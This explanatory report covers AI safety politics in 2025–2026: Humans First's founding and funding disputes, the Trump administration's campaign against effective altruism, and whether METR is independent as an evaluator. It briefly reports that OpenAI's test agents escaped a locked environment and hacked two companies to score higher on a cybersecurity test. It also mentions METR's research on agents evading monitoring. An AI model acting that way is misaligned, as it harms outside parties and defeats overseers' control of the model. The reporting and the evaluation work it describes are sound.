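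Parents and safety advocates both wanted states to keep their AI laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year ban on such laws to Trump's budget bill. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, was alarmed because the ban would undo a child protection law Texas had just passed. The US Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* describes the range of opponents when the idea came back through the annual defence bill and a proposed executive order.

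In June 2026 the draft Great American AI Act, by a Republican and a Democrat in the House, threatened to divide the allies. It would make developers of the most powerful models hire independent, government-licensed auditors. In exchange, it would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* calls it the most serious AI safety bill so far, but warns that it might void some state child-safety laws without an adequate replacement. Safety advocates disagreed about whether to accept it. Someone who thinks AI could escape human control within a few years has a reason to trade some state laws for federal audits, but a parents' group has very little reason to. House Democrats signalled that they would oppose the bill, so the allies may not have to decide whether to support it.

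### Humans First and the populist right

Joe Allen used to cover AI for Bannon's *War Room*. He mainly objects to transhumanism, the idea that technology should carry people beyond the human condition, and he thinks it should especially trouble Christians. He never accepted that AI would probably destroy humanity, but he agreed with the "doomers" on enough to want a joint movement with them. By May 2025 he was summing up his views as "Humans First", according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. That summer he began talking to Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement.

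In January 2026, Zhang and a colleague at the Center incorporated the organization that became Humans First. It launched in March as a nonpartisan movement, with McCoy leading its left wing and Amy Kremer its right. Kremer is a veteran of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. She helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, though she took no part in the attack.

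About 75 people came to a Humans First meeting in a New York church that month. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes people with a wide range of political views. But Spitfire News reports that the audience seemed to lean liberal, that all three organizers who spoke came from the left, and that Allen sat silently in a back corner. The organizers as a whole were more politically mixed than the crowd.

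The joint movement lasted another month. In April, Humans First became a conservative group with Kremer as chair, and announced that the progressives would form their own organization. Kremer says the left and the right speak and organize too differently to share an organization. Transformer's reporter thinks online attacks on the group also played a significant part in the split. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left.

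Humans First was more effective once it had taken a political side. In May, Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported on a letter the group had organized, in which more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, asked for government testing and approval of the most powerful models before release. Within days, Trump had backed off a planned executive order on AI, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). He signed one in June, but it set up only voluntary testing. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* reports that Kremer still claimed it as a win, but it was at best a partial one, since she had asked for a system in which the government could refuse approval.

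Agreement across the parties also weakens as proposals get more specific. In September 2026, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference in Washington. Both wanted tighter rules and more accountable companies, but Sanders called for an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI altogether.

### Following the money

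The accusation that Humans First was a front appeared during the New York meeting. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, shared an article by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel in a post that drew more than 21 million views. The article, *Astroturf and EA Dollars* in The Dossier, called the group a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists had disguised as a grassroots movement. This is usually called astroturfing, which PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* defines as hiding a message's sponsors so that it seems to come from ordinary citizens. PauseAI's article accuses OpenAI of the same practice.

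Schachtel was right about who founded Humans First. Transformer confirmed that Center for AI Safety staff incorporated it, and Humans First organizer Jeremy Ornstein told NBC News that the Center had incubated it and lent it money. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) also says the group came out of the Center. This independent corroboration matters because Transformer's main funder, as it discloses, is Coefficient Giving.

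He was also right that the Center had received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's grantmaker. The grants described earlier total about $12.5 million. But the last was the exit grant of October 2023, which was meant to last about a year, and Humans First didn't exist until January 2026. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that early funding came from Open Philanthropy. That is true of the Center, but it can't be literally true of Humans First, because Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving two months before Zhang incorporated the group.

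Nobody has traced the loan. Kremer told Transformer that Humans First hadn't repaid it but declined to say how much it was, and the Center didn't answer Transformer's questions. She has said that the group took no money from Moskovitz and had already separated from the Center when she joined. The first claim fits the grant records for direct gifts. The second is misleading because the group still owed the Center money months later, and members of the Center had asked around for a conservative leader before Kremer got the job.

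Other claims fail outright:

- Schachtel wrote in The Dossier that the switch to a conservative group caused no internal backlash, and called this the final proof that the movement was fake. Allen left because of it.
- A Republican consultant claimed that photographs of protesters at a Humans First event were AI-generated. Transformer found this apparently incorrect, and its reporter counted more than 30 people at a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in heavy rain and wildfire smoke.
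- The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump advocacy group, produced a figure of $5.9 billion over six years, which the Washington Examiner presented as EA spending on the AI debate. By the Examiner's own description, the total covers left-of-centre political causes, grantmaking and lobbying, so it says little about AI.

The censorship charge is no better supported. Schachtel quotes no Humans First proposal to limit what an AI system may say. In March, the group asked politicians to refuse money from 11 AI companies, including Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, so if he influenced the group through his money, that did not stop it from including the company.

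The critics have a good case on disclosure. Schachtel found that the Humans First website didn't mention its founders, and the organizers confirmed the Center's role to reporters only after he had published. The Center responded on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". That is unusually blunt for an organization that once got about $19 million from EA-linked donors, but it doesn't answer people's question about whose money had started Humans First.

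Something similar happened in August 2026 with Irreplaceable, which recruits students to walk out of class in protest against AI and pays its organizers $2,000 a week. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reported that Irreplaceable's website named no donors. Ornstein works there as a strategist and also works at the Center for AI Safety. Effective altruists were told in an announcement the day before the launch that Irreplaceable had come from the Center, so they knew more about the campaign than the students it was recruiting. Irreplaceable may be the progressive half of Humans First under a new name, though nobody has confirmed this.

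### What allies need to know

Critics of the safety groups often hide their own donors. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, a pro-Trump 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which doesn't have to name its donors. But Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action, a safety group that lists transparency as its top AI policy issue, had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its political committees. Anonymous funding is more embarrassing for advocates who want AI companies to be transparent than for the companies' allies.

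A group can organize openly. Humans in Control, a cross-party group, wants an international ban on superintelligence until there is strong evidence that people can control it. Its founder set out the group's strategy in *Announcing Humans in Control*, posted on the rationalist site *LessWrong* and on the EA Forum, so opponents who quote it can't claim to have uncovered it.

Most protesters don't care about any of this. At a protest against a data centre in Kenilworth, hardly anyone who spoke to Transformer knew more about Humans First than its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the protest, learned that day from a reporter that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally. She shrugged it off because she was there to stop the data centre. Some progressives had already emailed her to ask what else Humans First stood for. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that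 conservative outlets were disavowing the group because they believed it was aligned with the left.

Kremer defended splitting the movement in two, saying "you can't accomplish anything if the people that you're working with don't trust you". The need for trust is also a good reason to publish the size of the loan.

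## The Trump administration's attack on effective altruism in September 2026

Humans First did not name its founders on its website, but a hostile writer identified them anyway. Six months later, the Trump administration made a similar accusation against Anthropic, a much bigger target. Anthropic's leaders had declined the EA label for years, which should have protected them if declining it protects anyone.

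### From the July letter to the September campaign

The events leading up to the attack began with a security failure at OpenAI. On 21 July 2026 the company disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman called it the first breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

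A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Standard, *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that they wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary. They weren't asking any company to slow down that summer.

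Dario Amodei, four other Anthropic founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed the open letter. According to The Decoder, the signatories agreed on little else. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. OpenAI itself backed the aim in a company statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

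On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and warned that AI developers sincerely think the technology could wipe out humanity this decade. His post drew more than 170 million views. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked the government and the companies to coordinate on limiting the speed of development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it within hours.

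Trump rejected the idea almost immediately. On 14 September he told Nvidia's chief executive, "The robots will not be taking over," and he called the whole thing a hoax. According to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), he also posted that people would soon find out whom the doomsayers were working for. The New York Post then linked Amodei and others who wanted a slowdown to effective altruism.

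The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Emil Michael, the department's head of technology, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". By 17 September, Gold (2026) was writing in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration had cast effective altruists as the enemy.

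Officials did make a substantive argument that slowing down would let China overtake the United States. One can judge that argument without knowing anything about effective altruism. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, suggests that opponents of regulation attacked EA to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

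Little of the vocabulary was new. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, spoke in September of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", but the previous November Fortune (2025) had reported his claim that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. He cited polling in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. This was weak evidence, because attitudes in the two countries could differ for many reasons unrelated to Open Philanthropy.

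Forlini also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric" as though it were part of the September campaign. Hegseth wrote it in February, when Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted access to its models for every lawful purpose. He was calling Anthropic's contract terms effective altruism seven months before Coxon resigned, and almost a year after Daniela Amodei told Wired that she didn't identify with the terminology.

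### The memo

In the week of 21 September, a memo on effective altruism began circulating inside the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, say a Trump political adviser who doesn't work for the White House wrote it. AFP later called it a "White House memo", which suggests an official document, but nobody has shown that the administration commissioned the memo or adopted its claims.

The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and prefers "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also mentioned abortion, veganism, rights for "digital minds" and Bankman-Fried in the memo, but didn't connect Bankman-Fried to any of those causes.

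The memo lists Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who "built the network". The adviser calls their family and professional ties "the Anthropic knot", including Daniela's marriage to Holden Karnofsky. But the memo doesn't directly tie Dario to veganism, abortion or shrimp. To make that link, a reader has to connect him to the movement and the movement to its strangest ideas, then assume that he holds them.

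Some of this has a basis, since Amodei's pledge and his past work for Open Philanthropy make him an early supporter with influential friends. But calling him a builder of the network is an exaggeration, because Ord, MacAskill, Karnofsky and Hassenfeld founded its main organizations.

His denials didn't keep him out of the memo, but because of them, both Axios articles mentioned that he doesn't claim the label. Anthropic might have fared worse if it had openly called itself an EA company, but there is no way to test this.

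The choice of Amodei as the target suggests that other things mattered more than the effective altruism label. Altman, Musk and Hassabis had also called for a slower pace, and Open Philanthropy had once made a large grant to Altman's company. Yet sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. He had already fallen out with the administration, whose allies thought his company employed too many Biden-era liberals. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting with the president because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird". It may have helped Altman that his friends had blamed effective altruism for his dismissal in 2023.

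### Tracing people back to the movement

Conservative writers and activists treated people much less famous than Amodei the same way. The Stanford Review claims to have found a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists that ran from the July letter through Coxon's resignation to Amodei's essay. Its strongest evidence is that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter, which both disclosed. The Review then tried to connect both nonprofits and several people to EA.

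| Person or group | Link that The Stanford Review draws | What the link amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Page Hedley, Guidelight | EA Forum account since 2015 and a talk at a 2016 EA conference | Real participation, about ten years ago |
| Page Hedley | A director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025, which received $17.9 million from FTX's fund | The job is a strong tie, but the FTX fund had collapsed before he arrived |
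| Page Hedley | Senior adviser to the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving | A current tie, though the money goes to the institute and not to Guidelight |
| Steven Adler, Guidelight | Worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder the Review calls an effective altruist | Weak, because the Review gives no evidence about the founder |
| Steven Adler | Gave to a political committee that also gets money originating with Anthropic | A shared cause; he received nothing |
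| Encode AI | Support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute | Documented funding, with no amounts |
| Redwood Research | Grants from Coefficient Giving, FTX's fund and others | Documented funding |
| Buck Shlegeris, Redwood | Once dated Caroline Ellison, a Bankman-Fried associate who went to prison | Acquaintance only |
| Jacob Coxon | The timing of his post and of the first reposts | Evidence of planning, none of EA |

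Hedley is the strongest case, and a reader who wants to know who organized the letter is entitled to hear about Longview. Encode's funding is also real. But the Review says that both nonprofits have ties to EA through "financial backing" and then produces no grant to Guidelight at all. It also repeats its mistake about Jaan Tallinn running the Future of Life Institute. (It makes similar charges against METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood.)

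These accounts often list past jobs and marriages together as if they were equally informative. The Review mentions that Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote that investigation, is married to Paul Christiano and that she worked at Open Philanthropy for years, but the job is much better evidence of her outlook. Conference talks are weak evidence of someone's views, since Musk spoke at an EA conference in 2015 and nobody in the administration concluded that he was an effective altruist.

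The Review wrongly says that the letter's signatories called on the government to slow AI development and that they included "1,300 employees from each" of the American frontier labs, which would be several thousand people. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, copied the public list on the first day and found 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Reporters gave a total of more than 1,200 the next day, so the Review's 1,300 is probably a later total for all the companies together.

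The letter had 867 named signatories on the first day, so someone could test the theory by drawing a random sample of them and a sample of colleagues who didn't sign. They could then count how many in each group have worked for an EA organization, taken an EA grant or signed the 10 percent pledge. If the signatories had many more ties, EA would plausibly explain part of the letter's support. Tracing only the organizers' ties can't show this, much as the Center for AI Safety's grants couldn't explain why Geoffrey Hinton signed its 2023 statement. Robert O'Callahan, a Christian programmer from New Zealand, wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He can't speak for the rest, and sincere people can still sign a statement drafted by a lobby.

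The most suggestive part of the investigation concerns Coxon. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet Encode's general counsel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo were among three accounts that reposted the thread within 15 minutes. Some of these people almost certainly knew he was about to post. But employees who denounce their company usually talk to the press and tell a few allies first, whatever their philosophy. The Review cites no grant, job or forum account that ties Coxon to EA.

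It also points out that Anthropic ranks second among contributors to Ted Lieu's campaign and first among contributors to Jay Obernolte's. Lieu, a Democrat, and Obernolte, a Republican, both introduced AI bills on 23 July. American companies can't give directly to candidates, so rankings like these add up donations from employees and company political committees. Voters should know about these ties to Anthropic, but they count as ties to EA only for someone who has already decided that the two are the same.

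The conservative online researcher who writes as DataRepublican focused less on grants than on beliefs. The essay announcing DataRepublican's map of the EA network claims that effective altruists need to show only that the chance of extinction isn't zero, because extinction outweighs everything else in their calculations. Karnofsky, whose grantmaker funded much of the field, rejected exactly this argument, and Nanda's case for working on AI risk depends on a probability of at least 1 percent.

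DataRepublican also suggests that effective altruists may feel bound to stop AI development "by any means necessary". But the movement's largest funder wouldn't support even a pause, which led Holly Elmore to give up her place in the movement, and Joe Carlsmith left that funder to work for Anthropic. DataRepublican also reads Rethink Priorities' research as equating 32 shrimp with one human, but concedes that the researchers say they weren't assigning absolute worth.

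The essay's better argument is that nobody can calculate the value of the far future and that people who claimed to foresee it have often used the claim to coerce others. This is a serious objection to longtermism, but it doesn't apply to Coxon, who was writing about the next four years. DataRepublican even gives an example of someone reaching an EA conclusion without EA. A conservative might oppose research on dangerous viruses because of a 1 percent chance that one escapes and kills 10 million people, even if the research would probably prevent an epidemic. If so, worrying about a small chance of an AI disaster isn't evidence that a person belongs to the network.

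*The $43 Billion Machine*, an earlier attempt to map the movement that the Bull Moose Project published in June, was also inaccurate. It put Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings in the same class of funders as Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, though Hoffman had suspected effective altruists of causing the crisis at OpenAI.

### Denials, defences and silence

Anthropic's leaders stuck to their existing answers. According to Olvera, much of the movement wasn't speaking up. She defended it on 8 October by listing work missing from the headlines, such as early funding for the campaign to build more housing and support for bans on pesticides used in suicides. She also distanced EA from the people most confident of doom, whom she called a loud minority, and noted that MacAskill had been disappointed by the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the best-known statement of their view.

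Olvera adds that many people she knows who work on chips, cybersecurity and nuclear risk "would rather not be called 'AI safety'". So the label that researchers adopted partly to avoid EA is now gaining bad associations of its own, and some researchers are dropping it too.

Peter Singer defends effective altruism in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He says he first took the Department of War's post for satire, and asks how an administration that created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He cites GiveWell's estimate that the $2.6 billion given to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks effective altruists care only about AI, but it doesn't answer the administration's complaint about AI, which Singer acknowledges was the part of EA that had angered it.

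Zachary Robinson can't deny a connection to effective altruism, because he runs its central charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. In November he told AFP that the attention was a chance to open up rather than retreat. He thought the movement could explain itself better. "Our ideas are just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes," he said, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He said EA was "on an up right now", pointing to attendance at its New York conference in mid-October. He also repeated that it would be false to say EA is AI safety, and that global health had received much more money than AI for many years.

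Attendance at an EA conference suggests that the campaign hadn't frightened off EA's core members, but it is a poor guide to how outsiders feel, because people who had quietly left wouldn't have come. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that EA has no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a spokesman may help explain why so much of the public defence came from individuals.

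The attack did not win EA much support on the left. Futrelle (2026) wrote in The Nation article *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that the movement's excesses were far worse than the doomerism Trump complained about. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in The New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced EA as a justification for hoarding wealth. A researcher who dropped the EA label in 2023 to please progressives could therefore find it just as awkward in 2026, for different reasons.

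### Polls, bills and the midterms

During the campaign, a Politico poll found that 63 percent of Americans believed AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini took this as a sign that anti-AI feeling had grown since the attacks began. It may have, but a single poll can't show growth, and the 2023 poll that the Center for AI Safety cited, which worded its question differently, had already found that 61 percent held a similar belief.

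We couldn't infer the campaign's effect even from a clear rise in concern about AI. In the same weeks, Americans were hearing about escaped AI agents, Coxon's resignation and warnings from the heads of several AI companies, any of which could have alarmed them more than a slogan could reassure them. Average concern might also hardly change if the attacks made Republicans less worried about AI and Democrats more worried. A pollster could isolate the effect by describing the same AI bill to two random groups and telling only one that effective altruists support it.

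Later results have the same weakness. A University of Massachusetts poll found that 23 percent of Americans thought Trump had handled AI well and 57 percent thought he had handled it poorly, but respondents could have been thinking about data centres, jobs or Trump himself. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* reports that 56 percent of voters in one poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more named corruption, the cost of living and other issues. The Center has an interest in the result, but it says the effect of AI on the congressional races is unclear. The votes on data centres were much clearer, as voters restricted or rejected them in 44 of the 45 ballot questions with complete counts.

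The campaign's effect on legislation is even harder to see. Lieu and Obernolte had introduced their bills before it began, and Curi and Caputo were still calling AI safety a bipartisan issue when they reported on the memo. Forlini describes a fear that the attacks would end this bipartisan agreement. The fear is reasonable, because a Republican may hesitate to co-sponsor a bill that the president's allies associate with shrimp and open borders, but nobody has yet shown that either bill lost a supporter this way. From January the Democrats will be able to bring up AI bills without Republican leaders' consent, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

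The attack continued on campus in mid-November. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* accuses the Centre for Effective Altruism of paying recent graduates to recruit students. The Centre did advertise for paid campus organizers who could "build rapport with" 18-year-olds, and students should know when a friendly acquaintance is being paid. The Salient also claims that these organizers pretend to be undergraduates, but the parts of the job advertisement it quotes don't tell them to.

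Although the administration had called AI safety a hoax, Trump's AI task force met that same month to discuss how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks by AI agents, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. The task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, talked about national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The task force announced no mandatory rules.

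## METR and the question of independent evaluators

If AI companies report their own safety incidents, someone outside the companies has to check the reports. The best-known organization doing this work is METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. In his September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies and named METR as a suitable one, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Critics soon pointed out that METR and Anthropic came from the same community.

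### From ARC Evals to METR

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years as a researcher. She wanted a neutral organization to develop tests for AI and, by her own account in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. She built a team called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's nonprofit. TIME describes her as the sole founder, while Infobae reports that ARC hired her to lead the project. In December 2023 the team became a separate nonprofit called METR. It had 20 employees a few months later, and by November 2026 it listed 25 technical staff alone.

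METR mostly measures what AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer, can do without help. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can finish half the time. To estimate it, researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and give the same tasks to the model. A model that finishes half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours has a time horizon of four hours. A long horizon isn't dangerous in itself, but a system that can't work alone for long is unlikely to escape human control.

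METR also reviews the companies' own risk assessments, looks for ways an AI agent could evade a company's monitoring, and investigates incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Most of this work needs the companies' cooperation. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 evaluations and reviews, 19 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three tested models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Amodei's proposal is mostly about the period before release, when METR needs permission to examine a model.

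People who argue over whether METR is independent often mean different things. They may be asking whether it is independent of AI companies, of effective altruist funders, or of a way of thinking that the companies and funders share. METR is more independent in some of these senses than in others.

### Independence from the companies

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier labs. It doesn't charge for its risk assessments. It does accept free access to models and large numbers of free tokens, the units of text that companies bill by. Some free use is unavoidable because METR has to run a model to test it, but METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, so it has to raise less money.

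METR has shown that it will contradict a company. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI systems speeding up AI research, and said the company's report didn't adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It was equally wary of its own survey of 349 technical workers, which asked how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was 1.4 to 2 times, and METR warned readers to be sceptical of the size of that increase.

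Weak reasoning in a report embarrasses a company but does it little harm. No one yet knows how METR and Anthropic would behave if a finding threatened a major product launch.

METR's access used to depend on informal arrangements, and some people credited it with more oversight than it had. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 were informal pilots, and that it did not yet have the formal arrangements and promises of access it thought outside evaluators needed.

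Anthropic gave METR more formal access in October 2026, after a dispute. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes earlier talks in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings. It can still require narrow redactions, but METR can tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it agrees with the redaction.

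Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition much better than the operational one, since its six employees work in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's laptops. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators and decides how much each may see. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest of three tiers, needs permission to publish, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. That may be a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable.

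Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because regulators assign whole teams of examiners to large banks and rotate them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He still preferred the arrangement to having none. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or about 880 for each METR researcher, so METR has to choose what to examine, and readers of its reports need to know what it left out.

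Infobae notes that METR's staff include former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that the labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, so METR has to compete with the labs for the same people. Having worked at a lab can make someone harsher toward it as easily as kinder, as Barnes's departure shows. Future jobs are a bigger worry, because a researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years has a reason not to offend it now.

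### Independence from effective altruist funders

In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had received funding commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, about five times the total of Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020. Many of METR's named supporters have no particular connection to EA, such as the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative run from TED, the conference organization.

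Other supporters are close to the movement. METR receives money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and by Effektiv Spenden, a German group that directs donations to effective charities. It has also received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. ARC received grants from both FTX's fund and Open Philanthropy in 2022, the year Barnes started her team there. Those grants are evidence about METR's origins, not its current funding.

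METR's public list of supporters doesn't include amounts, so readers can't work out how much of METR's funding comes from EA. Coefficient Giving isn't on the list, although the list ends with "many others". METR could answer much of the criticism by publishing the share of its income from each large donor.

Tallinn's money raises a second problem, because he led Anthropic's first large funding round. METR's rule against donations from lab employees, as stated on its website, doesn't mention investors. An Anthropic engineer with a few shares can't give METR $500, but an early investor with a far larger stake could support it through a fund. Tallinn was giving money to AI safety a decade before Anthropic existed, so he has an obvious motive besides profit. But the gap in the rule exists whatever a donor's motives, and it isn't limited to effective altruists. Eric Schmidt, who made his fortune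 at Google, funds METR through his philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, and METR has run a pilot assessment with Google DeepMind.

METR's refusal of company money probably makes it more dependent on EA, because effective altruists have been unusually willing to fund research on AI catastrophes. Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes a different approach. It argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that its field should imitate larger, established industries and that evaluators should be fairly paid. A paid evaluator needs fewer donors, but its client can threaten to replace it with a less critical one. Public money avoids both problems. METR gets some from Britain and a small amount from a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

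### Independence from a shared outlook

Some allegations about METR's staff are better supported than others. The Blaze, repeating the New York Post, reported that Barnes had close ties to effective altruism in college, and that METR's chief scientist and several other staff came from Oxford. An Oxford background is weak evidence, since nearly all of the university's more than 20,000 students have nothing to do with EA. Ajeya Cotra's earlier job at Open Philanthropy is better evidence, and so is Barnes's use of the EA Forum to raise money for METR, since she evidently expected to find donors there.

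METR and Anthropic also have overlapping social circles, since Christiano is Amodei's former housemate, but that would be a poor reason to reject a particular finding. METR criticized Anthropic's survey on grounds such as sample size, which a statistician with no connection to EA could check. Anyone can also dispute METR's time-horizon measure by choosing different tasks or timing different people. A software company that dismisses extinction risk could use the same measure to plan its hiring.

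METR's stated mission doesn't require longtermism either. METR warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems that are more capable than people and pursue conflicting goals. Its reason for concern is that most people don't want this to happen, which is an argument based on people alive today.

A shared outlook has more influence on which questions METR asks. METR has tested whether AI systems can work alone, speed up AI research and evade monitoring. It hasn't specialized in biased hiring software or chatbots' effects on lonely teenagers, which an evaluator with Timnit Gebru's priorities would probably examine first. If Anthropic's safety team and METR's six researchers all believed that deceptive AI was the main danger, they might check each other's work on deception carefully and both miss a different danger, even if they were all honest and no money had changed hands.

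Conservative critics fear that METR's bias will lead it to exaggerate the danger of AI, while others fear that it will make the companies look responsible. Both could happen, since a reviewer who shares Anthropic's fears might be too pessimistic about AI and too trusting of Anthropic. One way to test for these biases would be to give the same risk reports to METR and to a team with no EA history, then compare their conclusions about each company.

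### Bak-Coleman's objection

The AI Evaluator Forum, an alliance of twelve research groups that includes METR, published an open letter asking companies to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026) replied on 28 November, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, that the groups themselves don't meet this standard. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move freely among them. One of his examples is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who also advised another evaluator, Transluce, when it was founded.

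He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity were called "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator "Cleaner Futures". He expects the reply that some of these billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, but he doesn't think this helps, because the public judges the whole structure. He is also partly right about the money, since a foundation still has more to give away when its Anthropic shares rise. His comparison with tobacco is weaker, because tobacco companies paid for research that played down the harm of smoking, whereas many of METR's EA-linked donors give because they think AI is dangerous.

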